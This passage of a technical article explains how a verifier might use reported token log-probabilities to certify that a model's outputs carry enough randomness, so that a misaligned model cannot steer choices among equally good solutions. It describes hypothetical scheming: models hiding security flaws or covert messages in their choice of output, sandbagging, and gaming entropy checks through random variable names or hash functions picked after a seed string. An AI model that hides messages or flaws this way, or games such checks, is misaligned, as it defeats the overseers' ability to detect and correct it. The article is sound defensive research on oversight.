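# Using a model's reported token log-probabilities to certify output entropy

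## Why output entropy is required and how reported probabilities could prove it

A language model answers a prompt by computing probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and software then draws each token at random according to those probabilities. Entropy measures, in bits, how much randomness this process contains. Certifying a model's output entropy means establishing, for a verifier who does not run the model, that its answers to a prompt carry at least a stated number of bits. The verifier sees only what the serving stack returns. The serving stack is the software and hardware between the model's weights and the user, including the sampler that draws each token and any gateway. Some serving stacks return a log-probability with each token, which is the logarithm of the probability reported for that token given everything before it. If those numbers are right, a few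 hundred answers can be enough for a certificate that would otherwise require billions. The need for such a certificate comes from a problem in AI safety about what a model can do with choices that nobody checks.

### The exploitable search problem

*Unexploitable search*, a 2025 paper by Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could exploit tasks that have many equally good solutions. For example, many different programs can pass the same tests, and training that rewards correct code rewards them all equally. The model could always pick the correct program that leaves an opening for a later attack, or the one whose wording hides a message for later misuse, and still earn full reward. Pfau and Irving consider only low-stakes tasks, where no single failure is a catastrophe, because the danger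 there comes from a goal that the model pursues across many queries.

Their formal version has an input *x*, an output *y* and a known reward between 0 and 1. The agent must keep its average reward within a small margin of a near-optimal agent's. Within that margin, it may either try to maximise a secret second reward or use its choice of *y* as a communication channel, encoding extra bits *z* that are unrelated to the prompt. Pfau and Irving care mostly about the secret reward, but the channel is easier to define because its definition doesn't involve an unknown goal. They also argue, roughly, that without a high-capacity channel from *z* to *y*, a model could not easily optimise a secret reward.

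A commenter objected to their leading example, in which a deceptive AI gives sound advice on which experiments to run but systematically leaves out what the researchers have overlooked. The commenter called this ordinary sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), since a judge comparing two answers would prefer the one that mentioned the gap. The commenter saw the central case as an answer that does well on everything a judge can check but also contains, say, a very subtle security flaw. The authors' side replied that research sabotage still differs from sandbagging when the flaw is hard to explain to a human, or when the harm builds up over many steps that no reviewer sees all together.

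The proposed remedy is to have the model spread its probability evenly over the equally good programs. The sampler's random numbers then determine which one is output, so the model can't steer the choice. GFlowNets, a family of training methods that aim to produce each solution in proportion to its reward, would leave no room for *z* if training reached the optimum. A simpler related method is the entropy penalty, which lowers a model's training score when its token choices become too predictable.

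Pfau and Irving object to relying on this for two reasons. First, they expect the maximum-entropy policy to be intractable to find in most cases, so a proof about that policy is little evidence about the model one actually has. Second, a model that falls short of the maximum can raise its token entropy without becoming safer, for instance by randomising variable names. The second objection applies to certificates as much as to training, because 40 bits of entropy from random variable names would meet a 40-bit requirement.

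They also rule out a trick from theoretical computer science that measures how many good solutions there are. It requires the solution to have a hash (a short scrambled fingerprint) of *k* zero bits and raises *k* until reward drops. No efficient algorithm can meet this requirement when *k* is large, and they think *k* could reach the thousands for a model that hides flaws across hundreds of lines of code by varying whitespace, comments and names.

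Pfau and Irving propose a game. Bob picks a classifier that labels some outputs "evil" and does not show it to Alice, who then writes an output. Bob wins if the classifier flags her output and he can produce one with a similar score that it does not flag. Alice cannot know which property Bob will pick, so she has to diversify. With unlimited computing power, she ends up drawing uniformly from the high-reward outputs, which they concede is the same maximum-entropy optimum as before. They hope the game will help in practice. If Bob may only use classifiers that a short prompt can express, arbitrary renamings of variables do not affect the game, since no short prompt describes them.

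The commenter was not persuaded, and objected that a set of classifiers that can detect evil will also contain the negations of those classifiers. Bob could use the negations to punish Alice for being good, and Alice would then be evil about half the time. The respondent answered that harmful properties are hard to satisfy together without visibly losing reward, and that it may be enough to stop Alice from serving the same hidden goal across many queries. Pushing the total probability of harm close to zero would take a much stronger assumption, and the respondent doubted that it holds for backdoors in code.

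The main counter-proposal in the comments drops the game and keeps the model close to human imitation. Humans continue the AI's answers from any point partway through, as effectively and safely as they can. A second model is trained to imitate these continuations, and the first is penalised for its KL divergence from the second (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another). Unlike an entropy penalty, which rewards any kind of spread, this penalty discourages outputs that a human would be very unlikely to write. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Ryan Greenblatt's ideas that the comment links to, explains why the human has to start from the AI's own text. A scheming imitator could notice that a passage was machine-written, conclude that it was no longer in training, and put high probability on catastrophic answers. Training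 it on human continuations of machine-written openings removes that cue.

Pfau and Irving's side at first read the proposal as another penalty on tokens, but withdrew that reading and raised other concerns. The method keeps the system near human ability and needs fresh human writing during training, and neither suits the AI research they have in mind. *RL but don't do anything I wouldn't do* summarises a paper in which Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argue that a KL penalty keeps a model near the imitator but doesn't guarantee that it stays near the human, because an imitator allows unlikely actions in unfamiliar situations and reinforcement learning will find them. The sources report no experiments that settle these disputes. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open research problems, includes GFlowNets, maximum-entropy training and KL penalties as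 methods to test.

All of that concerns how to train a model. A companion list, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, poses the verifier's question of whether one can prove that a system makes no "use" of its free parameters and picks arbitrarily among equally good options. An entropy requirement is a partial and rather crude answer. It sets a minimum for how much of the choice the model left to the sampler's random numbers, and it helps only if nobody with a hidden purpose can predict those numbers. Its advantage is that entropy is a single, exactly defined quantity that a verifier can try to measure.

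### Entropy and surprisal

The surprisal of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit. Any face of a fair die has probability 1/6 and a surprisal of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs:

H(p) = Σ p(y) · log₂(1/p(y))

Min-entropy is the surprisal of the single most likely outcome:

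H_min(p) = log₂(1/max p(y))

Shannon entropy and min-entropy are both 1 bit for the fair coin and 2.58 bits for the fair die, since every outcome is equally likely. If the die is loaded so that a six comes up half the time and each other face one time in ten, a six has a surprisal of 1 bit and each other face 3.32 bits. The Shannon entropy is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.32, or 2.16 bits. The min-entropy, which is never larger than the Shannon entropy, falls to 1 bit. A gambler who always bets on six wins half the time, and min-entropy measures only that chance, while Shannon entropy also reflects the variety among the other five faces.

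### From tokens to whole outputs

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a language model as a function from a context to a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The network computes a raw score for every token, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The sampler draws a token from this distribution, the inference software appends it to the context, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. Each token's probability therefore depends on the prompt and all the answer tokens before it.

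The probability of a whole answer is the product of these conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is their sum:

log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(y_T | y₁ … y_T−1)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has probability 1/64, and its surprisal is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The last token has to be the special one that ends the answer. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) defines the possible outputs as all finite sequences that finish with this end token. Without it, "yes" and "yes, but" would overlap, and the probabilities of all answers would not sum to one. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) defines a token's log-probability as the natural logarithm of its probability. Dividing by 0.693 converts to bits, so an answer whose token log-probabilities sum to −27.7 has a surprisal of 40 bits.

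### What samples alone cost

Suppose the verifier requires 40 bits of entropy in the answers to one particular prompt. It sends the prompt 400 times, starting fresh each time, and collects the outputs. What can it conclude about their entropy from the text alone?

The obvious method is to treat the observed frequencies as probabilities and compute their entropy. If all 400 answers differ, each has a frequency of 1/400 and the estimate is log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits. This is the highest estimate the method can give from 400 answers, whatever the model's true entropy.

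Better estimators exist, though they do not rescue the verifier. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, worked out how well any method can do with *n* independent draws from a distribution over *N* possible outcomes. For the best estimator, facing the least favourable distribution, the mean squared error is, up to constant factors,

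(N / (n log N))² + (log N)² / n

once *n* exceeds a constant multiple of N/log N. Below that, no consistent estimator exists and the error stays bounded away from zero. Wu and Yang credit the N/log N threshold itself to earlier work by Valiant and Valiant. They also quote the mathematician Dobrushin, who wrote in 1958 that estimating the one number H ought in principle to be easier than estimating every probability separately. He was right, but only by a logarithm, since learning the whole distribution takes a number of draws proportional to *N*.

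A distribution needs at least 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes, about 1.1 trillion, to have 40 bits of entropy. Dividing that number by its natural logarithm, 27.7, gives roughly 40 billion draws, up to a constant factor, while the verifier has 400. The requirement is even larger in practice because *N*, the number of possible outcomes, has to cover every answer the model might give, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different strings of a hundred tokens. Wu and Yang's figure is for the worst case, and an easier distribution might need fewer draws, but a verifier who does not trust the other side has no grounds for assuming an easier one.

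Estimating entropy from samples alone takes many samples because very different distributions can produce samples that look alike. A source that picks uniformly from 2²⁰ (about a million) answers has 20 bits of entropy, and 400 draws from it will all be different about 93 percent of the time. A uniform source with 40 bits will also almost always give 400 different answers. The lower-bound proofs refine this idea by constructing distributions with different entropies whose samples are nearly impossible to tell apart.

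### The shortcut through reported probabilities

Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, or negative log-probability, of an output, so a verifier can estimate it by sampling. If each of the 400 outputs comes with its token log-probabilities, the verifier sums them for each output, changes the sign, converts to bits, and averages the 400 results. No output has to appear twice, and the calculation does not involve *N*. If the surprisals lie within several bits of one another, 400 of them are enough to estimate the mean to within a fraction of a bit.

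In research on distribution testing, draws that come with their probabilities are called "probability-revealing samples", a model that *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (2022) attributes to Onak and Sun. In a setting that also allows queries for the probabilities of items not drawn, *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014) gives an entropy estimator whose number of samples grows only as a power of log *N*. The first term in Wu and Yang's formula is the squared bias that comes from having too few samples to see most of the outcomes. Averaging correct surprisals avoids this bias, leaving only ordinary sampling noise of the size of the second term. The method is also routinely used for language models. For example, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of a model's continuations by sampling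 several of them and averaging their summed negative log-probabilities.

A researcher who runs the model on their own machine can read the right probabilities directly, but the verifier has to take them from the stack. The outputs are sampled from the actual distribution, *p*, while the returned log-probabilities describe the reported distribution, *q*. The two can differ without any dishonesty. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) distinguishes the entropy of the model's softmax distribution from the entropy of the generated tokens, which also depends on the sampling procedure. If a stack reports the softmax probabilities but samples more conservatively, *q* will not match *p*.

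The 40-bit requirement applies to *p*, but the verifier's average uses the logarithms of *q*. A stack could pick each answer at random from a stored list of 2²⁰, which gives 20 bits of entropy, and attach token log-probabilities that add up to 45 bits. The verifier would average 400 surprisals, get 45 bits, and very likely see no repeated answer.

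## Choosing which entropy to certify and over which outputs

Even if the reported log-probabilities are accurate, the verifier has to decide what the 40 bits should measure before collecting any outputs. This is because a model can put all its randomness where it isn't useful, or write text that looks random only to someone who lacks the model's information.

### The whole output and the choice that matters

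Suppose the prompt asks for a program with 15 variables. The model picks each variable's name at random from eight equally likely ones, which gives 3 bits per variable and 45 bits in total. It always imports the same library. The verifier averages 400 correct surprisals and gets 45 bits. If a hidden purpose works through the library, those 45 bits don't protect against it, because the sampler had no influence on the choice of library.

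Let *f*(Y) stand for any feature that one can read off the output Y, such as the library it imports. The entropy of the output then splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(f(Y)) + H(Y | f(Y))

The last term is the average entropy that remains in the output once the feature is known. It cannot be negative, so the feature never has more entropy than the output. In the example, 45 = 0 + 45. The same inequality holds for min-entropy, because a feature's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that share it, so the most likely feature is at least as probable as the most likely output. A certificate for the whole output therefore gives only an upper limit on the entropy of the choice that matters, but the verifier needs a lower limit.

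Generated code shows this pattern. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models of the GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 generation to write the initial code for a database project, 100 times each at default settings. Seven of them imported the library SQLAlchemy every time, and the eighth did so 99 times. Even at 99 percent, whether a program uses SQLAlchemy carries only 0.08 bits of entropy. Library choices varied more in other projects. For deep learning, Claude 3.5 Haiku used scikit-learn in 82 percent of its answers, TensorFlow in 75 percent and PyTorch in 25 percent, often in combination. None of this suggests bad intent, and SQLAlchemy's popularity may well explain the database result, but the sampler's random numbers had almost no effect on whether the models chose SQLAlchemy.

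For a choice with few options, the verifier can estimate entropy by counting how often each option appears. With eight possible libraries and 400 outputs, the entropy of the observed frequencies is too low by about 0.01 bits on average, and the sampling error is about 0.1 bits at worst. Counting doesn't use log-probabilities, so it still works if the stack reports them wrongly. However, a choice among eight options has at most 3 bits of entropy, so it can't meet a 40-bit requirement. The verifier has to set a separate threshold for it, say 2.5 bits, or apply the 40-bit requirement to a combination of at least 14 such choices. That combination has more than a trillion possible values, too many to estimate its entropy by counting.

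### Grouping outputs by meaning

Research on detecting unreliable answers already has a version of *f*. *CoE* (2026) restates Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 definition of semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers that entail one another, adds up the probabilities in each group, and takes the entropy over groups. Paraphrases fall into the same group, so they don't inflate the entropy. More recent variants form the groups differently. For instance, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) turns each answer into a vector and groups nearby vectors.

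For code, *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) groups programs by their behaviour. Because program equivalence is undecidable in general, the method runs each pair of programs on a set of test inputs and puts them in the same class if every result agrees. Differences in variable names therefore don't affect the grouping. In a worked example from *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), several differently written snippets from one model all fall into a single functional group, so the entropy is zero.

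The rule for grouping outputs can determine the result. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL. Grouping the programs with a language-inference model, which judges whether one text entails another, put most of them in one group, because such models can't tell functionally different code apart. The paper replaced it with a language model that judges whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. Its judgements of equivalence had a precision of 93 to 97 percent when checked against actual execution. For a certificate, splitting outputs that belong together is the more serious error, because it raises the measured entropy and can let a bad model pass. Merging outputs that should be separate lowers the measured entropy, so the verifier may reject a good model.

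Grouping by behaviour is still the wrong choice for the exploitable search problem, which concerns differences between equally good solutions. Two programs that pass the same tests belong to one functional group even if they use different libraries or only one of them contains a security flaw. The verifier has to group outputs by the property that could serve a hidden purpose. *Unexploitable search* gives one way to do this from a written description, which is to compare an output's probability with and without the description in the prompt and label the output by whether the description makes it less likely. A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so counting is enough. The verifier can reuse the same 400 outputs for several properties, but it still has to think of each one.

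Log-probabilities do not directly give the entropy of a feature with too many values to count, because the probability of a group is the sum over all its members, and 400 samples may contain only a tiny fraction of them. The published scores avoid this difficulty because they only need to rank answers by reliability. The definition in *CoE* also normalises each answer's probability for length, which Bouchard and colleagues define as taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would count as 1/4 instead of 1/64, and an entropy computed from such numbers is not the entropy of anything the model samples. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) also describes a version called cluster-assignment entropy, which replaces the probabilities with the observed frequency of each group. This is the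 same as the counting method, so it cannot exceed 8.6 bits for 400 outputs.

A better solution is to ask for a format that puts the choices first and in fixed wording, such as a block of import lines at the top of the program. The log-probabilities of those tokens then give the entropy of the choices directly. But the tokens must be the ones that determine what the program uses. When Twist and colleagues asked models which libraries were best for a project, the recommendations only weakly predicted which libraries the same models used in their code.

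### Shannon entropy or min-entropy

Suppose a model gives one fixed answer half the time and otherwise draws uniformly from 2⁸⁰ other answers. The fixed answer has a surprisal of 1 bit. Each of the others has a probability of 2⁻⁸¹ and a surprisal of 81 bits. The Shannon entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 81 = 41 bits, so the model meets a 40-bit Shannon requirement, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit because the fixed answer has probability 0.5.

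Longer answers widen the gap. If each varied answer carries 400 bits and the model gives one only a tenth of the time, the varied answers contribute 40 bits to the average entropy. The choice between fixed and varied adds 0.47, for a total of 40.47 bits, even though nine outputs in ten are the same fixed answer.

Computer security researchers had the same argument about programs that leak secrets. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) discusses an example by Smith in which one program reveals the whole secret with probability 1/8, while another always reveals only the last five bits. For a 32-bit secret with all values equally likely, an average of 27.8 bits of Shannon entropy remain after the first program and 27 after the second, so the first is slightly safer by that measure. But an observer who gets one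 guess will be right more than one time in eight after the first program, and about once in 134 million after the second. The paper adds that the order can reverse if the secret is not uniformly distributed, so even a guessing measure depends on assumptions about the source.

The US standards institute NIST chose min-entropy for hardware that generates random numbers, and its *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* calls it a very conservative measure. With 40 bits of min-entropy, a model would produce any particular answer at most once in 1.1 trillion attempts on average, and an answer from any list of a million at most about once in a million attempts. A Shannon entropy of 40 bits doesn't guarantee either limit. Min-entropy over whole outputs doesn't usefully limit how often the model produces something from a very large class, such as all programs that use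 one library, unless the verifier measures it on the library choice itself. NIST's tests also assume that the developer has made a good-faith effort, and a verifier can't assume this of a possibly misaligned model.

Min-entropy is closer to what the verifier wants, but an average of surprisals measures Shannon entropy. The average cannot reveal the most likely answer if that answer is missing from the sample. In the 41-bit example, about 200 of the 400 outputs would be identical, so the repetition would be obvious. But a fixed answer with a probability of one in a thousand would limit the min-entropy to 10 bits, and a sample of 400 outputs would miss it about two times in three.

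The verifier can also count how many of the same 400 surprisals are below 40 bits. In the example, half of them are. If none are, and the reported probabilities are right, the verifier can conclude with 95 percent confidence that answers with a surprisal below 40 bits make up less than 1 percent of the model's output. This guarantee is weaker than a min-entropy of 40 bits, but it rules out both of the models described above and needs no further samples. A verifier that requires a Shannon entropy should also make this check.

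### What the model already knows

NIST defines entropy relative to what one knows about a result before seeing it, and the verifier and the model may have very different information. Suppose each conversation contains a different 40-bit secret, such as an encrypted message, and the model has a numbered list of 2⁴⁰ equally good programs. It outputs the program whose number equals the secret. A verifier who pools outputs from many conversations sees programs spread evenly over the list, with 40 bits of entropy. But anyone who knows both the secret and the list can predict the program exactly, and an accomplice who knows only the list can recover the secret from the program.

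If Z is everything the model knows that varies between contexts, then

H(Y) = H(Y | Z) + I(Y; Z)

The conditional entropy H(Y | Z) is the average randomness left in the output once Z is known. The mutual information I(Y; Z) is the number of bits that the output reveals about Z. In the example, the 40 bits of pooled entropy are the sum of 0 bits of conditional entropy and 40 bits of mutual information. The pooled entropy is the same whether the sampler made the whole choice or the model used all of it as a covert channel, so it can't distinguish the safest case from the worst. The verifier needs H(Y | Z), where Z includes the system prompt, the conversation, retrieved documents, tool results and anything else the model can read.

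Log-probabilities measure this quantity because the model computes each token's probability from its full context, including any secrets. In the example, a correct report would give every token a probability of 1 and every output a surprisal of zero. The verifier does not need to know the secret. The method also works if the stack adds something that changes between requests, such as the time or a user profile, without the verifier's knowledge. Sending one prompt 400 times could then produce 400 different contexts, but each surprisal would still refer to the context that produced it, and their average would estimate H(Y | Z). Counting outputs would give the pooled entropy instead, so the verifier must be sure that the context is fixed before using counts.

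*Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) gives the rule that conditioning on a variable with *d* possible values lowers min-entropy by at most log₂ *d* bits. The same rule holds for Shannon entropy. If the model's context varies only in a 20-bit identifier, a pooled entropy of 60 bits leaves at least 40 bits after conditioning on the context. A context that includes documents or an earlier conversation can easily hold thousands of bits, and the rule then gives no useful lower bound.

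Averaging entropy over contexts can also hide a context in which the output is predictable. König, Renner and Schaffner (2008), in *The operational meaning of min- and max-entropy*, connect conditional min-entropy to the probability of guessing one variable from another. *Entropic measures of quantum information* separates two versions, one for the average chance of a correct guess and one for the worst case. Suppose a model's output has 45 bits of entropy in nine contexts out of ten and is fixed in the tenth, which contains a certain company's name. The average conditional Shannon entropy is 40.5 bits. The version of min-entropy based on average guessing is about 3.3 bits, and the worst-case version is zero. A certificate for one prompt avoids the averaging, but it doesn't cover other prompts, which may contain the company's name.

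Conditioning on everything in the model's context can also hide usable randomness. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model list the options for each decision in a task, such as the setting of a story. An external random number generator picks one option before the model moves on to the next decision, and the model writes the final text from all the picks. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 256 answers per prompt in open-ended chat, this gave 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary sampling at similar quality. The gains persisted under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so the token choices add no entropy. Fourteen decisions among eight options each would supply 42 bits, but the log-probabilities of the final text would show none of them because the picks are already in the context.

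The verifier may add the bits of an external random pick to the total only if the model fixed the options before the pick and the verifier trusts the generator that made it. In Gacha Decoding, the model writes its list before the pick, so it can't influence which option is picked, though it could still fill the list with eight options that share the same flaw. Geng and colleagues also tested seed prompting, in which the model receives a random string and an instruction to let the string inform its answer. Because the model sees the string before committing to anything, it could ignore the string or choose an interpretation that leads to a particular answer.

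Geng and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their token entropy tends to fall while the diversity measured by this method rises. If that continues, a requirement on token entropy alone will become harder for capable models to meet, even when their outputs are varied.

### Reasoning text before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, and the random choice may happen there. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) deliberately uses this by prompting the model to write a random string and then manipulate it to arrive at a choice. The models mostly used two procedures. One adds up the string's character codes and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of options. The other, a rolling hash, also weights each character by its position.

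DeepSeek-R1's choices were far from even when a plain prompt asked it to choose evenly between rock, paper and scissors. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of distance between distributions) from an even split averaged 0.106 over ten runs of 100 trials. The string method reduced this to 0.005, close to the 0.003 of a conventional random number generator.

Now let R be the reasoning and Y the answer. Suppose R contains a string of 20 characters, each drawn evenly from 64, and that nothing else in R varies. The string carries 120 bits. The model adds up the character codes and uses the remainder to pick one of eight libraries, so Y has 3 bits of entropy. Once the string is there, however, the answer follows from it, and the answer's tokens all have probabilities close to 1. A verifier that adds up the log-probabilities of the answer gets almost zero bits, while one that includes the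 reasoning gets 120. Neither is the entropy of the answer, which is

H(Y) = H(R, Y) − H(R | Y)

The joint entropy H(R, Y) of the reasoning and the answer is 120 bits. Once the answer is known, the reasoning still has H(R | Y) = 117 bits of entropy, because one string in eight leads to any given library. The difference, 3 bits, is the entropy of the answer, H(Y).

The joint entropy is easy to estimate if the stack returns the reasoning and its log-probabilities. The other term requires the probability of the answer averaged over all the reasoning texts that could have preceded it. If there are only a few possible answers, the verifier can estimate this by taking 400 reasoning texts, appending each candidate answer to each one as a forced prefix (text that the verifier fixes and the model must continue from), and averaging the probabilities that the stack reports for that answer. This fails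 for a 40-bit answer derived from a string. Each string leads to one of about a trillion answers, so an answer that followed one of the reasoning texts would have a probability of practically zero after the other 399. The verifier would need about as many reasoning texts as there are possible answers, and log-probabilities were supposed to make that much sampling unnecessary.

High entropy in the string also does not guarantee high entropy in the answer. Misaki and Akiba report such a failure in QwQ-32B, which can occur when the string always starts with the same digit and the model uses only the first character. They also prove that the choice becomes nearly uniform as the string grows longer, provided each character stays somewhat unpredictable given the earlier ones and the hash function is picked at random. A model could instead bias the answer by choosing the function after writing the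 string. With eight options, choosing between two functions would produce the target option 23 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent, and choosing among twenty would produce it 93 percent of the time.

Checking whether the string looks random doesn't help either. Misaki and Akiba had a model write 100 strings in sequence with greedy decoding and measured how much standard compression methods could shorten the result. The strings became harder to compress as the model reasoned for longer, and they described the strings as high-entropy. But greedy decoding from a fixed context gives the same text every time, apart from numerical noise in the hardware, so the entropy that matters to the verifier is zero. The strings differ because each one's context includes the strings before it.

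If the stack withholds the reasoning, the verifier can't compute H(R, Y) or H(R | Y), since both require R and its probabilities. It may still receive log-probabilities for the answer tokens. If these are correct, their average surprisal is H(Y | R), which is never larger than H(Y), so it is a valid lower limit. A verifier could require this limit to reach 40 bits, which would mean the randomness had to come from sampling the answer tokens. This would avoid counting randomness that exists only in the reasoning, but it would also reject models that do randomise their answers through a seed string in the reasoning. For a choice among eight libraries, the verifier can still count the answers even when the reasoning is hidden.

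## Finding out what the returned log-probabilities describe

The serving software changes the network's scores in several ways before it picks a token, and the returned log-probabilities may be computed before or after those changes. The verifier therefore has to know how the software gets from scores to a token, and at which point it computes the log-probabilities.

### From raw scores to a sampled token

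The softmax usually includes a setting called the temperature, *T*. If *zᵢ* is the raw score of token *i*, also called its logit, the token's probability is

P(i, T) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the tokens that were already likely. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

The sampler may then discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely ones. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*, and min-p sampling drops every token below a set fraction of the top token's probability. The sampler rescales whatever remains so that it sums to one. In a vocabulary of four tokens, a temperature of 0.5 followed by a top-k of 2 has this effect:

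| Token | Raw probability | After temperature 0.5 | After top-k of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.727 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.182 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.75 bits | 1.19 bits | 0.72 bits |

The stack samples tokens from the distribution in the last column. If it reports log-probabilities from the first column, the verifier will calculate an average surprisal of 1.2 bits per token instead of 0.72.

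Top-p and temperature also interact. With a top-p of 0.7 and a temperature of 1, the sampler keeps A and B. At a temperature of 0.5, A's probability alone exceeds 0.7, so the sampler always picks A and the token has no entropy.

Penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, and a frequency penalty subtracts more with each appearance. At a temperature of 1, a presence penalty of 0.7 roughly halves the odds of a used token relative to an unused one. The adjusted probabilities still depend only on the text so far, so multiplying them together gives the correct probability of the whole output.

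Format constraints, such as a rule that the output must be valid JSON, remove every token that would break the format. Suppose the format requires an opening brace, and the model gives it a raw probability of 1/32. The brace is certain to appear, but its raw surprisal is 5 bits. Eight such tokens would add 40 bits to the verifier's sum without adding any randomness. This matters if the verifier enforces a fixed format to put the important choices first in the output.

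Many stacks also use speculative decoding to save time. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. If the draft model gave a proposed token a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.25, the stack keeps the token half the time. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model gave less probability than the large model did. This rule reproduces the large model's distribution exactly, so the large model's log-probabilities are the correct ones. A looser rule that keeps more of the draft would be faster, but the output distribution would match neither model's.

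Generation can also stop at a length limit before the model produces its end token. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has a default limit of 128 tokens at its native endpoint. When this happens, the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the cut-off text, which is still what the verifier needs. If an output finishes but the serving stack leaves the end token out of its list, the sum of the negative log-probabilities is too low, which is an error on the safe side.

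### Raw and processed log-probabilities

vLLM, another widely used open-source serving program, can return four kinds of numbers. The operator chooses between log-probabilities and logits, and between raw values from before any adjustment and processed values from after all of them. The default is raw log-probabilities, which, as its guide warns, "do not reflect the final adjusted probabilities used during sampling". vLLM's sampler computes them first and only then applies the list of allowed tokens, banned words, score adjustments, penalties, temperature, min-p, and top-k or top-p, in that order.

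The previous version of vLLM instead took the returned log-probabilities from the scores it used for sampling. However, when the FlashInfer library handled top-k and top-p, vLLM skipped its own truncation step, so the log-probabilities reflected the temperature but not the truncation. An upgrade or a different library could therefore change what the numbers described without changing the response format.

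Processed values can also be wrong. vLLM's current code uses greedy decoding when the temperature is below 0.00001, but it then computes log-probabilities as if the temperature were 1, even in processed mode. An output of 100 tokens that each had a probability of 0.75 would have a reported surprisal of 41.5 bits, although greedy decoding has no entropy. The verifier would still notice that all 400 outputs were the same.

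Unlike vLLM, SGLang returns "post-sampling values" by default, though the operator can switch on an option to return the original, pre-temperature values instead. That option's description mentions temperature but not truncation, so the verifier should test for truncation separately.

The verifier may also not know the sampling settings. If a request omits them, SGLang by default takes several, including temperature and top-p, from a configuration file that comes with the model. A verifier that sends only a prompt could get outputs sampled at a temperature of 0.6 without asking for it.

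The simplest solution is to request a temperature of 1 and no truncation, penalties, token biases or format constraints, because raw and processed log-probabilities are then the same. But the certificate covers the model only at those settings. If users get answers at a temperature of 0.6, the verifier has to collect its 400 outputs at 0.6 and needs the processed log-probabilities.

### Which models return log-probabilities

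Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how common log-probabilities are on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers and 500 models. They sent the prompt "x" to all 813 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23 percent) returned log-probabilities on request. Azure and Fireworks returned 5 per token, xAI returned 8 and the others 20. The 164 endpoints included all of xAI's available models, several of OpenAI's, such as the GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

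Open-weight models are still the easiest case in late 2026, because whoever serves them decides what to return. SGLang can return a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary. vLLM returns at most 20 by default, but according to an answer on its user forum, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, the operator can raise the limit to the full vocabulary.

OpenAI's newer models are harder to certify. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available parameters differ by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that models in the GPT-5 series rejected requests with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". GPT-5.1 was an exception and returned some log-probabilities. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another forum thread,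 has a user-made table in which reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, though GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper alternative to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, lacks that setting. If the earlier rule still applies, a verifier cannot get log-probabilities from the model in any mode. This is an inference from older models, and one test request would show whether it is correct.

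Whether Google's models return log-probabilities can depend on the interface used to reach them. The reference pages of LangChain, a library for connecting programs to models, describe a setting that returns between 1 and 20 candidates per token. But in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a user reports that Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint rejected the same kind of request for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chauvin and colleagues found a similar difference for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which on 24 September 2025 began to require at least 16 output tokens per request through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own interface.

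### Honest reasons to withhold or round the numbers

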